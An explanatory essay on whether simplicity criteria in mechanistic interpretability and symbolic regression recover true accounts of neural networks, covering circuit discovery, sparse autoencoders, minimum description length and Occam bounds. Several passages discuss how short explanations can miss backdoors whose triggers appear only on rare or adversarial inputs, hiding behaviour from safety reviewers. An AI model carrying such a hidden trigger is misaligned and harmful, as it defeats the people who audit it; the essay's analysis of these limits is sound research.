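# Are simpler algorithms extracted from neural networks truer?

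## What is an extracted algorithm, and why do search methods prefer short ones?

An extracted algorithm is an equation, program, circuit or set of components that researchers propose as an account of what a trained neural network computes. Finding one is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that turn a network's inputs into its outputs. Researchers usually do this by explanation search, in which they go through many candidates, by hand or with software, and score each on how well it reproduces the network and how simple it is. A parsimony criterion is any rule that favours smaller candidates, such as a penalty for each connection kept. Whether such rules lead to truer accounts of a network is an open question, because the network may do things on a few inputs that a short account leaves out.

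A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, the input is text that has been split into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and converted into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only this procedure, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

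Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know every parameter of a network exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any number inside the network mid-computation, yet still may not know how it does its job. Knowing what task the network performs doesn't reveal its method either. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Researchers therefore need to reverse engineer networks, a process that Sharkey and colleagues divide into taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

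### Four kinds of extracted algorithm

The most readable result is a formula or a program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks and converted them into Python code. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which the researchers interpreted as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. Once the states are bits or integers, a lookup table describes the network completely. Symbolic regression, which searches for both the structure and the constants of a formula that fits data, can then look for an expression that generates the table.

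Michaud and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn the task, then for the labelling of clusters that gave the shortest program, then for the shortest of the correct Boolean formulas on their list. They counted a task as solved only if the program made no mistakes, so they used expression size to choose between candidates that already fitted perfectly. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the same idea more loosely, using a language model to write Python programs that approximate single attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text.

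A circuit is the set of components and connections that researchers think perform one task in a model. Given the words "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, favours endings above 17, and a circuit for this behaviour is a small part of the model that does the same. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, which kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, or edges. ACDC starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one the edge would carry on a prompt that gives no reason to prefer a late year, then compares the model's predictions before and after.

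Such a substitution is called an ablation. It replaces a component's output with zero, an average or its value on another input, to test whether the component matters. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another input because zeros and averages can arguably push a model into states far from any it would normally reach. They compare the pruned model's predictions with the whole model's using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are equal. If the whole model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pruned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If removing an edge raises the average divergence over the prompts by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

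That threshold is the parsimony criterion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that raising it gives smaller circuits and lets them differ more from the full model. *MechRL* (2026) instead counts edges and, when circuits are equally faithful, rates the one with fewer edges as better.

A dictionary of features describes a network's activations instead of its wiring. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons, and a typical pattern might be one that appears whenever the text mentions Siamese cats. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training objective, which the autoencoder minimises on average over a large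 body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and zᵢ is the strength of entry i. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, with λ setting the weight of the penalty.

Finally, parameter components are pieces of a network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The neurons involved may be spread over several layers, but a single component could hold the fact, and deleting that component would not change the output on inputs that don't use it. The components must add up to the original parameters, each should be simple, and as few as possible should be active on any input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor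 method to a small language model and needed an average of 205 of roughly 10,000 pieces at each position in the text. Their method penalises the number of pieces an input requires, and adds a penalty for each piece that grows slightly faster than its frequency of use.

These criteria penalize different things. An edge in a circuit adds the same penalty whether the task relies on it for every prompt or for one in a thousand. A dictionary entry or a parameter component adds a penalty only where it is active, so keeping a rarely active one adds little, although it also improves the average fit only slightly.

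### Why searches favour short accounts

Search methods prefer short algorithms partly because people have to read and check them. Proving that no smaller circuit would do requires testing every subset of the circuit's edges. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) puts the number of subsets at 8,192 for a circuit of 13 edges and 2⁴⁰⁰ for a circuit of 400. The researchers who described a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small could not test every subset of its 26 attention heads, so they tested samples of subsets instead.

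A search also needs a reason to leave parts of the network out, because the complete network reproduces itself perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues note that without a demand for simplicity, one could call the entire model a single component and declare the decomposition finished. A neuron-by-neuron description would be just as accurate, but Braun and colleagues argue that it would be needlessly long, with parts that each mix several roles.

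Another reason to prefer short algorithms is the belief that simplicity is a sign of truth. Braun and colleagues motivate their method by minimum description length, the principle of choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression because a short account has to use real regularities in what it describes, though they add that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. This belief needs its own argument, because the practical reasons for preferring short algorithms are not evidence that the network itself is simple. A small circuit is easier to check even when the network is complicated, and a search needs a stopping rule either way.

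It is also unclear what to count. Researchers want a short description of a computation, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the number of active components is only a proxy for that, with no principled general measure to replace it. Sharkey and colleagues describe how this proxy can mislead in dictionaries. A feature for words beginning with "e" may not activate on "elephant" because "elephant" has its own feature, which saves one active feature but makes the first feature's description false. "Smallest" is ambiguous as well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates four notions of a minimal circuit. The weakest requires only that the circuit contain some component whose removal breaks it, while the strongest requires that no smaller circuit exist. ACDC tries edges one at a time in a fixed order, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit.

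### Three senses of "true"

Calling an extracted algorithm true can mean that its outputs match the network's on average over some chosen inputs, that they match on every input, or that it goes through the same steps as the network. A made-up network with ten inputs, each 0 or 1, can illustrate the difference. It outputs 1 when the first two inputs, a and b, differ, and 0 when they are equal. If the other eight inputs are all 1, it gives the opposite answer.

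There are 1,024 possible inputs, and the exception covers four of them. The short account "a differs from b" therefore agrees with the network 99.6 per cent of the time, which makes it close to true on average and false as a statement about every input. With only AND, OR and NOT available, one can write that account in four operations:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

A short program can include the exception. It computes this value, uses seven ANDs to check whether the other eight inputs are all 1, and combines the two results with the same four-operation pattern. This takes fifteen operations if the program stores and reuses both results. The eleven additional operations correct four answers.

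Matching the steps is a further matter. Suppose the network works out whether a and b differ by checking two cases:

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

This takes five operations and gives the same answers as the four-operation formula, so a search for the shortest correct formula would return steps that the network does not take. Ablation can expose the mismatch. Leaving the exception aside, forcing the network's value for "a AND NOT b" to 0 makes the network fail only when a is 1 and b is 0. No single operation in the shorter formula produces that pattern of errors when forced to 0.

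In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 distinct formulas of limited depth for "a differs from b". In one tiny network trained on the task, they found 85 circuits that each computed it without error. They report that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation.

Most practical work aims for an extracted algorithm that agrees with the network on average. Faithfulness usually means how closely the algorithm reproduces the network's behaviour on a stated set of inputs, so a faithfulness score means little without knowing that set. Researchers usually measure faithfulness with the rest of the network ablated. This condition is artificial, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well than another circuit of the same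 size.

An account is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task, including backup routes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) measures both faithfulness and completeness with simple ratios. One circuit of 11 neurons predicts the word "eat". On its own, it gave that word 95 per cent of the probability that the full model did, compared with 100 per cent for a perfectly faithful circuit. Setting all the neurons in a complete circuit to zero would leave none of the probability, but setting these 11 to zero left 20 per cent, so something outside the circuit was also supporting the answer.

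*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* can require agreement on every input when the inputs are Boolean, but nobody can check this by enumeration for language models. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and accepts up to 512 at a time, so the number of possible full-length inputs has more than 2,400 digits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation should match a model's intermediate stages as well as its outputs. They call this explanatory faithfulness, and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation to aim at. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that any complex system has one correct decomposition. They think the right level of description depends on what the researcher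 wants to understand, predict or control. This dispute matters less for rare inputs, because an account that gives the wrong output on four inputs is wrong about those four at any level of description.

### The part that short accounts leave out

An extracted algorithm's residual is the network behaviour it fails to reproduce. For "a differs from b", the residual is the network's behaviour on the four exceptional inputs. That behaviour comes from rare computation, which is computation that changes the network's output on only a small share of inputs. The central question is whether a preference for short explanations systematically excludes rare computation.

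The error can also come from the sample rather than the preference for short formulas. If a researcher draws 200 of the 1,024 inputs at random, with repeats allowed, there is a 46 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the four exceptional inputs, and the short formula then fits it perfectly. If one of the four is drawn, it still has little weight in an average over 200, and the penalty for eleven more operations decides the outcome only in this case.

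Barez and colleagues write that components outside a circuit may still handle edge cases, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues defend leaving out nearly inactive circuitry, arguing that this shortens a description drastically and keeps its predictive power for "almost all cases we might care about". Their defence is reasonable for the circuitry they have in mind, which matters only when someone ablates a very particular set of components on a very particular input.

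It is weaker for a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger is enough to produce the behaviour, without any contrived ablation. Barez and colleagues list the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed, including finding intentions that a model's outputs hide, verifying that a model lacks some capability, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. In each of these, a safety reviewer may care most about behaviour that ordinary test inputs seldom bring out. If the eight extra inputs in the Boolean example were a password, the reviewer would be looking for the four cases that "a differs from b" gets wrong.

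## Why would a simpler explanation be more likely to be true?

Occam's razor is the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. There are two main mathematical arguments for it. The first is that the hypothesis that compresses the data best is also the most probable, if we start by assuming that shorter hypotheses are more probable. The second is that a rule from a limited list is unlikely to fit a large random sample by luck. Both arguments are mathematically correct, but neither guarantees that a short explanation of a network covers its behavior on rare inputs.

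### Short messages and probable hypotheses

Minimum description length compares hypotheses by the length of a message. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have a list of inputs, and that the sender wants to transmit a network's outputs on them. The sender describes a rule for predicting the outputs, then lists the corrections. For data D and a hypothesis H, the total length in bits is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

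where L(H) is the length of the rule and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. Statisticians call this a two-part code. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, give the version that researchers have often used for yes-or-no outputs. If the rule makes k mistakes on m examples, the corrections take as many bits as it takes to single out k examples from m. Ten mistakes in 1,000 examples take about 78 bits, and a perfect rule needs no corrections. Some searches for physical equations minimise a similar sum.

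The sum has a second reading in terms of probability. The receiver has to know where the description of the rule ends, so no rule's codeword can be the beginning of another's. In any code with this property, the values of 2^−L(H) add up to at most one, which means that they can serve as prior probabilities, the degrees of belief that someone holds before seeing the data. The best code for the data under a given hypothesis likewise takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits. Adding the two lengths is then the same as multiplying two probabilities:

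2^−(L(H) + L(D|H)) = P(H) × P(D|H)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives the data. The hypothesis with the shortest total message, meaning the rule plus the data encoded using it, is therefore the most probable. Each extra bit in a rule halves its prior probability, so a rule that is ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times as probable for the two to be equally likely.

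This doesn't show that short hypotheses are probable, because that belief is built into the code. Someone who thinks a complicated rule is likely can give it a short codeword, and minimising the total length will then favour it. Length automatically limits only the average probability of rules. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, and the probabilities of the rules they describe can't add up to more than one. The average 100-bit rule therefore has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever anyone believes, though a particular one could still be almost certain.

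### What a perfect fit on random examples guarantees

The Occam bound, which Blumer and three colleagues published in 1987, needs no beliefs about which rules are likely. Suppose that a researcher lists N candidate rules, draws m examples at random and finds a rule that fits them all. A rule with an error rate above ε fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule on the list fits the whole sample is therefore at most N × e^(−εm). Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

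ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

which is the form that Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) use in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

Suppose a 100-bit rule fits 10,000 random examples perfectly. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit rules, so ln N is 69.3, and for 99 per cent confidence ln(1/δ) is 4.6. Dividing their sum by 10,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.74 per cent on the rule's error rate. For a 1,000-bit rule that also fits perfectly, the limit would be about 7 per cent. The longer rule might be more accurate, but the sample gives less assurance of its accuracy.

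Circuits take more bits to describe than their size suggests. Specifying which 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges ACDC kept takes about 700 bits. If a circuit of that size gave the same top answer as the full model on all of 1,000 random prompts, the bound would only put its error rate below 49 per cent. This is the worst case, and the true rate would probably be much lower.

Most extracted algorithms also make some mistakes on the sample, and the guarantee is then looser. In the version that Grünwald and Langford give, the error rate is at most

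observed error rate + √((ln(1/P(H)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For a 100-bit rule and 10,000 examples, this adds 6.1 percentage points to whatever error rate the researcher observed.

Both versions limit how often a rule is wrong, but its errors could all fall on one rare kind of input. If a trigger appears in one input in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of not containing it. A rule that ignores the trigger could then fit the sample perfectly and have a tiny error rate, yet be wrong every time the trigger appears. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same distribution as the sample. An attacker who inserts the trigger on purpose draws inputs from a different distribution, and the rule could be wrong on all of them.

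Simplicity can guide predictions outside the sampled distribution, but only if we assume that the true model is the simplest one that fits the training region. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained a small network to copy three numbers, using inputs near four corners of a cube. It also copied correctly near the other four. They then trained networks to copy near the first four corners but do something else near the rest. These networks had larger weights, which was the researchers' measure of complexity. Their theorems show that penalising complexity recovers the true model when the assumption holds. A network with a backdoor probably breaks the assumption, because a simpler network without the backdoor would behave identically on ordinary inputs.

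### Short rules or short lists?

The derivation of the Occam bound uses the number of rules on the list, not their length. Herrmann based an objection on this in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for studying what a learner can achieve with a limited number of examples. In this framework, an Occam algorithm is a learning method that returns a fairly short rule consistent with its examples. Blumer and colleagues had proved that such methods learn efficiently. Herrmann argued that they succeed because they consider a limited number of candidates, and that a method that considered equally many of the most complex candidates would need no more examples. He concluded that if the original theorem justifies Occam's razor, then his own very similar theorem justifies an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

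*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a short note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes the same point with prime numbers. Shalizi gives every program a serial number and, with n examples, considers only the programs whose number is a prime no larger than n. There are only about n/ln n of these, so the bound becomes as tight as one likes as n grows, even though most of them have enormous serial numbers and must be long. A random set of programs as sparse as the primes would do equally well.

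Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that Herrmann's method is not well defined. One function can have infinitely many representations, so there may be no most complex ones to choose. They also reject his claim that Occam algorithms depend on a hidden assumption that some rule on the list resembles the true one closely enough to fit the sample. An Occam algorithm's length limit is always at least the length of the true rule, so the list includes that rule. An arbitrary list might not include it unless the person making the list already knows something about the answer. Length is convenient because it cannot fall below zero, so a learner who knows nothing about the answer can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until the list includes the true one.

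Even so, they accept Herrmann's conclusion that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Any other quantity with a natural minimum could organise the search, and they regard the preference for short rules as practical. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem that all learning methods perform equally badly when averaged over every possible target function. A preference for simplicity helps only if the targets people care about tend to be simple.

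In explanation search, it is hard to know when to stop raising the limit, because a researcher can see whether a rule fits the sample but not whether the list includes the truth yet. In the earlier Boolean example, if the sample lacked the four exceptional inputs, the search would stop at the short formula and the researcher would have no sign that it was wrong. Mingard and colleagues ran an experiment in which there usually was a sign. They capped the complexity of the functions that a learner could choose and gave it 100 of the 128 possible inputs. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learner usually couldn't fit the sample. The sample contained most of the inputs, so it was unlikely to miss the parts that made the target complex.

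Sterkenburg defends a narrower principle in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) and in a sequel with the same main title (2025). He applies simplicity to whole classes of hypotheses and measures it by capacity, roughly the number of different patterns of labels that a class can fit. If a class can fit any sample, its fit to a particular sample is no evidence that it will perform well in general. A researcher who wants that evidence has to use a simpler class and accept a somewhat worse fit. A class can look simple and still have high capacity. The sine curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which they can produce every labelling by varying α. By this standard, the reason to trust an extracted program is that the researcher chose it from a restricted class, not that the program itself is short.

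### Short in which language?

Herrmann also objected that length depends on the language of description. The usual attempt at a neutral measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers substitute something they can compute, such as the size of a compressed file. A standard theorem limits how much the choice of programming language matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

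K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The theorem holds because a program written in B will run in A with an interpreter for B in front of it, and c is the length of that interpreter. The constant is the same for every x, so it hardly matters when x is gigabytes of data, but extracted algorithms can be much smaller. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the theorem does not determine which of two explanations is simpler when their lengths differ by 50 bits.

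The Boolean example shows how much can depend on the choice of language. With AND, OR and NOT, the account "a differs from b" took four operations and the complete program took fifteen. In a language with a single operation for "differs from", they take one and nine. If the language also has an operation that checks whether eight inputs are all 1, the complete program takes three. Describing the exception therefore takes eleven extra operations in the first language but only two in the last, even though the network is the same. A search that narrowly favored the short account in the first language might well select the complete one in the last.

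Keinath-Esmail and Louis think that this dependence reflects something real about learning. Finding a rule that fits a sample can be computationally intractable when the rule must be written as an OR of a few ANDs, but feasible when it can be written as an AND of ORs, even though every rule of the first form has an equivalent in the second. The language can thus determine which rules a search can find, as well as which it prefers. For networks, choosing whether to measure simplicity by counting edges, program symbols or active features amounts to choosing a language, and learning theory alone doesn't determine which to use.

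### When every candidate is wrong

Scientists often use models they know are oversimplified. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of it can reproduce the process that generated the data. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review in *PNAS*, argues that simplifying a model often makes it misspecified. The review distinguishes two senses of parsimony. A parsimonious model may have few meaningful components, such as causes or mechanisms, or it may be inflexible, meaning that it could fit only a few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and parsimonious in the second. Researchers searching for circuits and features usually measure simplicity by counting components, whereas the Occam bound favors inflexible models.

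Having few components often makes a model easier to understand, but Dubova and colleagues warn that it can also make the model a worse guide to the world. In their example, LEGO sets for older children can appear more expensive than sets for younger children, cheaper, or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. In a simulation they describe, artificial scientists with misspecified models ended up with better models when they chose experiments at random than when they used their current theory to choose. Researchers who test a circuit only on prompts that seem relevant given that circuit could likewise end up with a worse model of the network.

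They conclude that parsimony and complexity are both useful, depending on the aim. A model with more adjustable numbers can predict better than one with fewer. In one demonstration they reproduce, the data came from a cubic curve, and polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both had low prediction error, while one of degree 20 did not.

Grünwald and Langford proved that more data does not always make up for a misspecified model. They constructed a yes-or-no prediction problem with one good rule and infinitely many bad ones. For example, the good rule might be wrong on 20 per cent of examples and each bad rule on 35 per cent. The bad rules are always right on easy examples, but their answers are random on the 70 per cent of examples that are hard. Because there are infinitely many bad rules, one of them will get every hard example in the sample right by chance.

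With 10,000 examples, listing the good rule's mistakes takes about 7,200 bits. Finding a bad rule that happens to make no mistakes means searching roughly 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ rules, and naming one of that many takes about 7,000 bits. The bad rule gives the shorter message, so minimum description length selects it, even though it is wrong on 35 per cent of new examples. Doubling the sample roughly doubles both totals, so more data never corrects the choice. By varying the error rates, Grünwald and Langford could bring the gap between the chosen rule and the best one to just under 16.1 percentage points. Bayesian prediction, which averages over the rules weighted by their probability, also does worse than the good rule however much data it has.

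This happens because the standard method turns a rule into a probability distribution by treating the rule's mistakes as random noise that is equally likely on every input. In this problem, no rule combined with a constant rate of noise gives the true probabilities. If one did, and had a nonzero prior probability, Bayesian inference would converge on it.

The same is usually true of readable explanations of networks. A short program or circuit seldom reproduces a network exactly, and its mistakes depend on the input. The explanation "a differs from b" is wrong on the same four of the 1,024 inputs every time, whereas a constant rate of noise would spread the same number of mistakes over all of them. The error-free programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted from small recurrent networks are an exception.

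The rule selected in the theorem is too complex, however, so the theorem does not show that minimum description length discards rare computation. The theorem also requires an infinitely rich class of rules and a prior that falls slowly along the list. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports the same kind of error in regression. When the noise in the data is uneven but the model assumes it is even, Bayesian inference moves to larger and larger models as data accumulate. The paper's remedy is to raise the likelihood, P(D|H), to a power often well below one, so that fit counts for less against the prior.

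Grünwald and Langford also show that a learner who picks the rule with the lowest Occam bound does approach the best available error rate. In the case with 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.49 for the lucky bad rule and about 0.22 for the good one, provided the good one has a short codeword. Both remedies penalise complexity more heavily than the standard methods do. They also aim for the lowest average error, and the rule that achieves it may still be wrong every time a rare trigger appears.

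### A network's residual is not noise

In most sciences, part of the mismatch between a law and the data comes from measurement error, so a physicist whose measurements scatter around a smooth curve has good reason not to bend the curve through every point. But a network's outputs contain no measurement error. The same input gives the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, so anything an extracted algorithm fails to reproduce is something the network computed.

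With noisy data, it makes sense to add L(H) and L(D|H) and let a shorter rule make up for some misfit. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that the terms can be separated for a network, because researchers have a complete description of it. Researchers can instead limit how far the explanation may depart from the network, then look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

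This removes one common reason for tolerating a residual, though the practical reasons remain. A researcher may also judge part of the residual unimportant, but the mismatch itself is no evidence for that judgement.

Much then depends on how the researcher measures the explanation's departure from the network. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one input in 100,000, and that on those inputs the KL divergence between the two is 10 nats, a very large disagreement. Averaged over all inputs, that is 0.0001 nats, which is below almost any practical limit. Gauderis and colleagues apply their limit to each component as well as to the final output, and let the user choose the inputs on which to measure the divergence. An explanation that omits a rare computation inside a component can still pass if the chosen inputs don't trigger that computation.

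### Does training favour simple functions?

Networks may nevertheless be simpler than their size suggests. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied a small network with seven Boolean inputs and one Boolean output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of this kind, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers set its parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. The frequent ones were all simple, in the sense that their tables of outputs compressed well. By extrapolation, they estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude. This matched an upper bound from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity,

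P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function.

This bound has almost the same form as the prior in the two-part code. That prior was an assumption, but experiments support it, at least for hypotheses about which function a small network computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern in the labels that an image-recognition network gave to 1,000 pictures.

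To test whether the bias matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues varied its strength by changing how widely the network's initial parameters were spread. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ functions fit each training set perfectly. The strongly biased networks predicted simple targets much better than the weakly biased ones, and both did badly on very complex targets. The function that a strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. If the training data miss an exception in the target, such a network may never learn it, and a short account that omits the exception would then be true of the network.

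The bias makes a given simple function far more probable than a given complex one, but it does not make networks simple overall, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^−K, so the two effects cancel. Mingard and colleagues found that a strongly biased network with random parameters was about equally likely to compute a function of almost any level of complexity.

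The bias also operates only among functions that fit the training data. If someone trains a backdoor into a network, the training data include examples with the trigger, and a successfully trained network has to fit them, however complex a function that takes. The experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that a network has elaborate exceptions that its training didn't require, but this doesn't extend to deliberate backdoors. The experiments also concern the function a network computes, which can be simple even when its implementation is complicated.

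*Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why the bias might arise. Fink composes random logic functions in layers and calculates how often each overall function results. With two inputs and one layer of composition, there are 4,096 combinations, of which 680 give the function that always outputs 0 and 168 give "a differs from b". As layers are added, the two constant functions come to dominate. The analysis does not cover training. Its result also depends on how simplicity is measured, because a function's probability depends only on how many settings of the inputs give the output 1. Copying the input a takes no operations, yet it is exactly as probable as "a differs from b". With many inputs, a detector that outputs 1 for a single password is nearly as simple as a constant by this measure, so a preference for this kind of simplicity would not rule out triggers.

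### Simplicity among other virtues

Gauderis and colleagues give conditions under which a shorter description of a network is guaranteed to provide a better explanation. They divide an explanation's complexity into two kinds. Representation complexity is the length needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, and interpretation complexity is the length needed to explain to a person what the parts mean. Rewriting the network in simpler parts, without changing its function, reduces representation complexity but may increase interpretation complexity. For instance, a rewrite might replace parts that correspond neatly to human concepts with fewer parts that do not. It improves the explanation only if it reduces representation complexity by at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity.

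That condition is hard to check, because interpretation complexity depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add another condition that is enough on its own to give the guarantee. The researcher has to choose a code in which any version of the network with a shorter description is also at least as easy to interpret, but this assumes most of what one would want to prove. The reason to expect such codes to work is a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Gauderis and colleagues say that their theorems do not assume the conjecture, and that compression will not produce better explanations of a network for which it is false.

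The guarantee is also about brevity for a human reader. The method starts from the requirement that a rewrite be faithful, meaning that it preserves the network's function. In practice, it only requires this within a tolerance and allows interpretations that don't cover every component. An explanation that satisfies both conditions could therefore omit a rare computation.

Philosophers of science usually treat simplicity as one of several good qualities in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect these qualities into a framework for mechanistic interpretability. They start from a case where two teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. They call a property an "explanatory virtue" if it reliably indicates truth, and they count simplicity as one, so they disagree with Pearl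 and with Keinath-Esmail and Louis. They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length, and its Kolmogorov complexity. They note that these measures may rank explanations differently.

They single out three virtues as the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the following score:

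log P(D|E) − k(E)

Here E is the explanation, D is the data it has to fit and k is a measure of complexity. If k is description length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, the score is the negative of the two-part code length, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit shortens the total message. Preferring explanations that are hard to vary therefore protects rare computation no more than preferring a shorter total message does. If adding an exception lengthens the explanation by more than it shortens the corrections, the version without the exception scores higher.

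Fruitfulness is an explanation's success on data that nobody had when it was made. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to performance on a held-out test set, which can come from the original distribution or a different one. In the second case, they imagine researchers looking for observations that would refute the explanation. A short explanation that ignores a trigger could do well on any number of new random samples but fail once such a search found the trigger.

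## Has preferring simple equations recovered true laws in physics?

Physics is a good place to test the preference for simple equations because physicists sometimes already accept a law for the data, and can otherwise generate data from a law they choose. The preference has a respectable history there. Desmond (2025) recounts in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* that physicists found parts of Planck's formula for the light from a hot body by fitting curves to measurements, and quantum mechanics later explained it. Symbolic regression automates this kind of work and has recovered some known formulas exactly. On astronomical data, however, the formula with the shortest description has often differed from the one that theory predicts. In one test, it lacked a limiting behaviour that the researchers had built into the data.

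### How programs search for formulas

Unlike ordinary regression, symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants. Programs usually store a formula as a tree, with operators such as + and × at the branching points and variables and adjustable parameters at the ends. A common measure of complexity is the number of nodes in this tree. A power law, θ₀x^θ₁, has five nodes: a multiplication, a power, the variable x, and the parameters θ₀ and θ₁.

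Most programs use a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random formulas and discards those that fit the data badly. It then makes new formulas from the survivors by changing part of one (mutation) or swapping parts between two (crossover). The cycle repeats until some formula is accurate enough or time runs out. Because the search is random, nobody knows how likely it is that the program missed a better formula.

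Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, removed this uncertainty for small formulas by trying all of them. Their program lists every valid tree shape up to a chosen size and fills each shape with every allowed combination of symbols. It merges formulas that differ only in notation, then finds the best parameters for each distinct formula. With eight symbols and up to ten nodes, there are 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 distinct formulas. The count grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so ten is about the practical limit, and a full run at ten nodes takes around 200 processor-hours. Up to that size, the program can miss the best formula only if it fails to find the right parameters.

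### Why the Pareto front needs a further rule

A search that rewards only accuracy will keep choosing longer formulas. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass through any N points with different x values, even if the data are noisy. Programs therefore usually report the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. These formulas form the Pareto front, where accuracy can't be improved without adding complexity.

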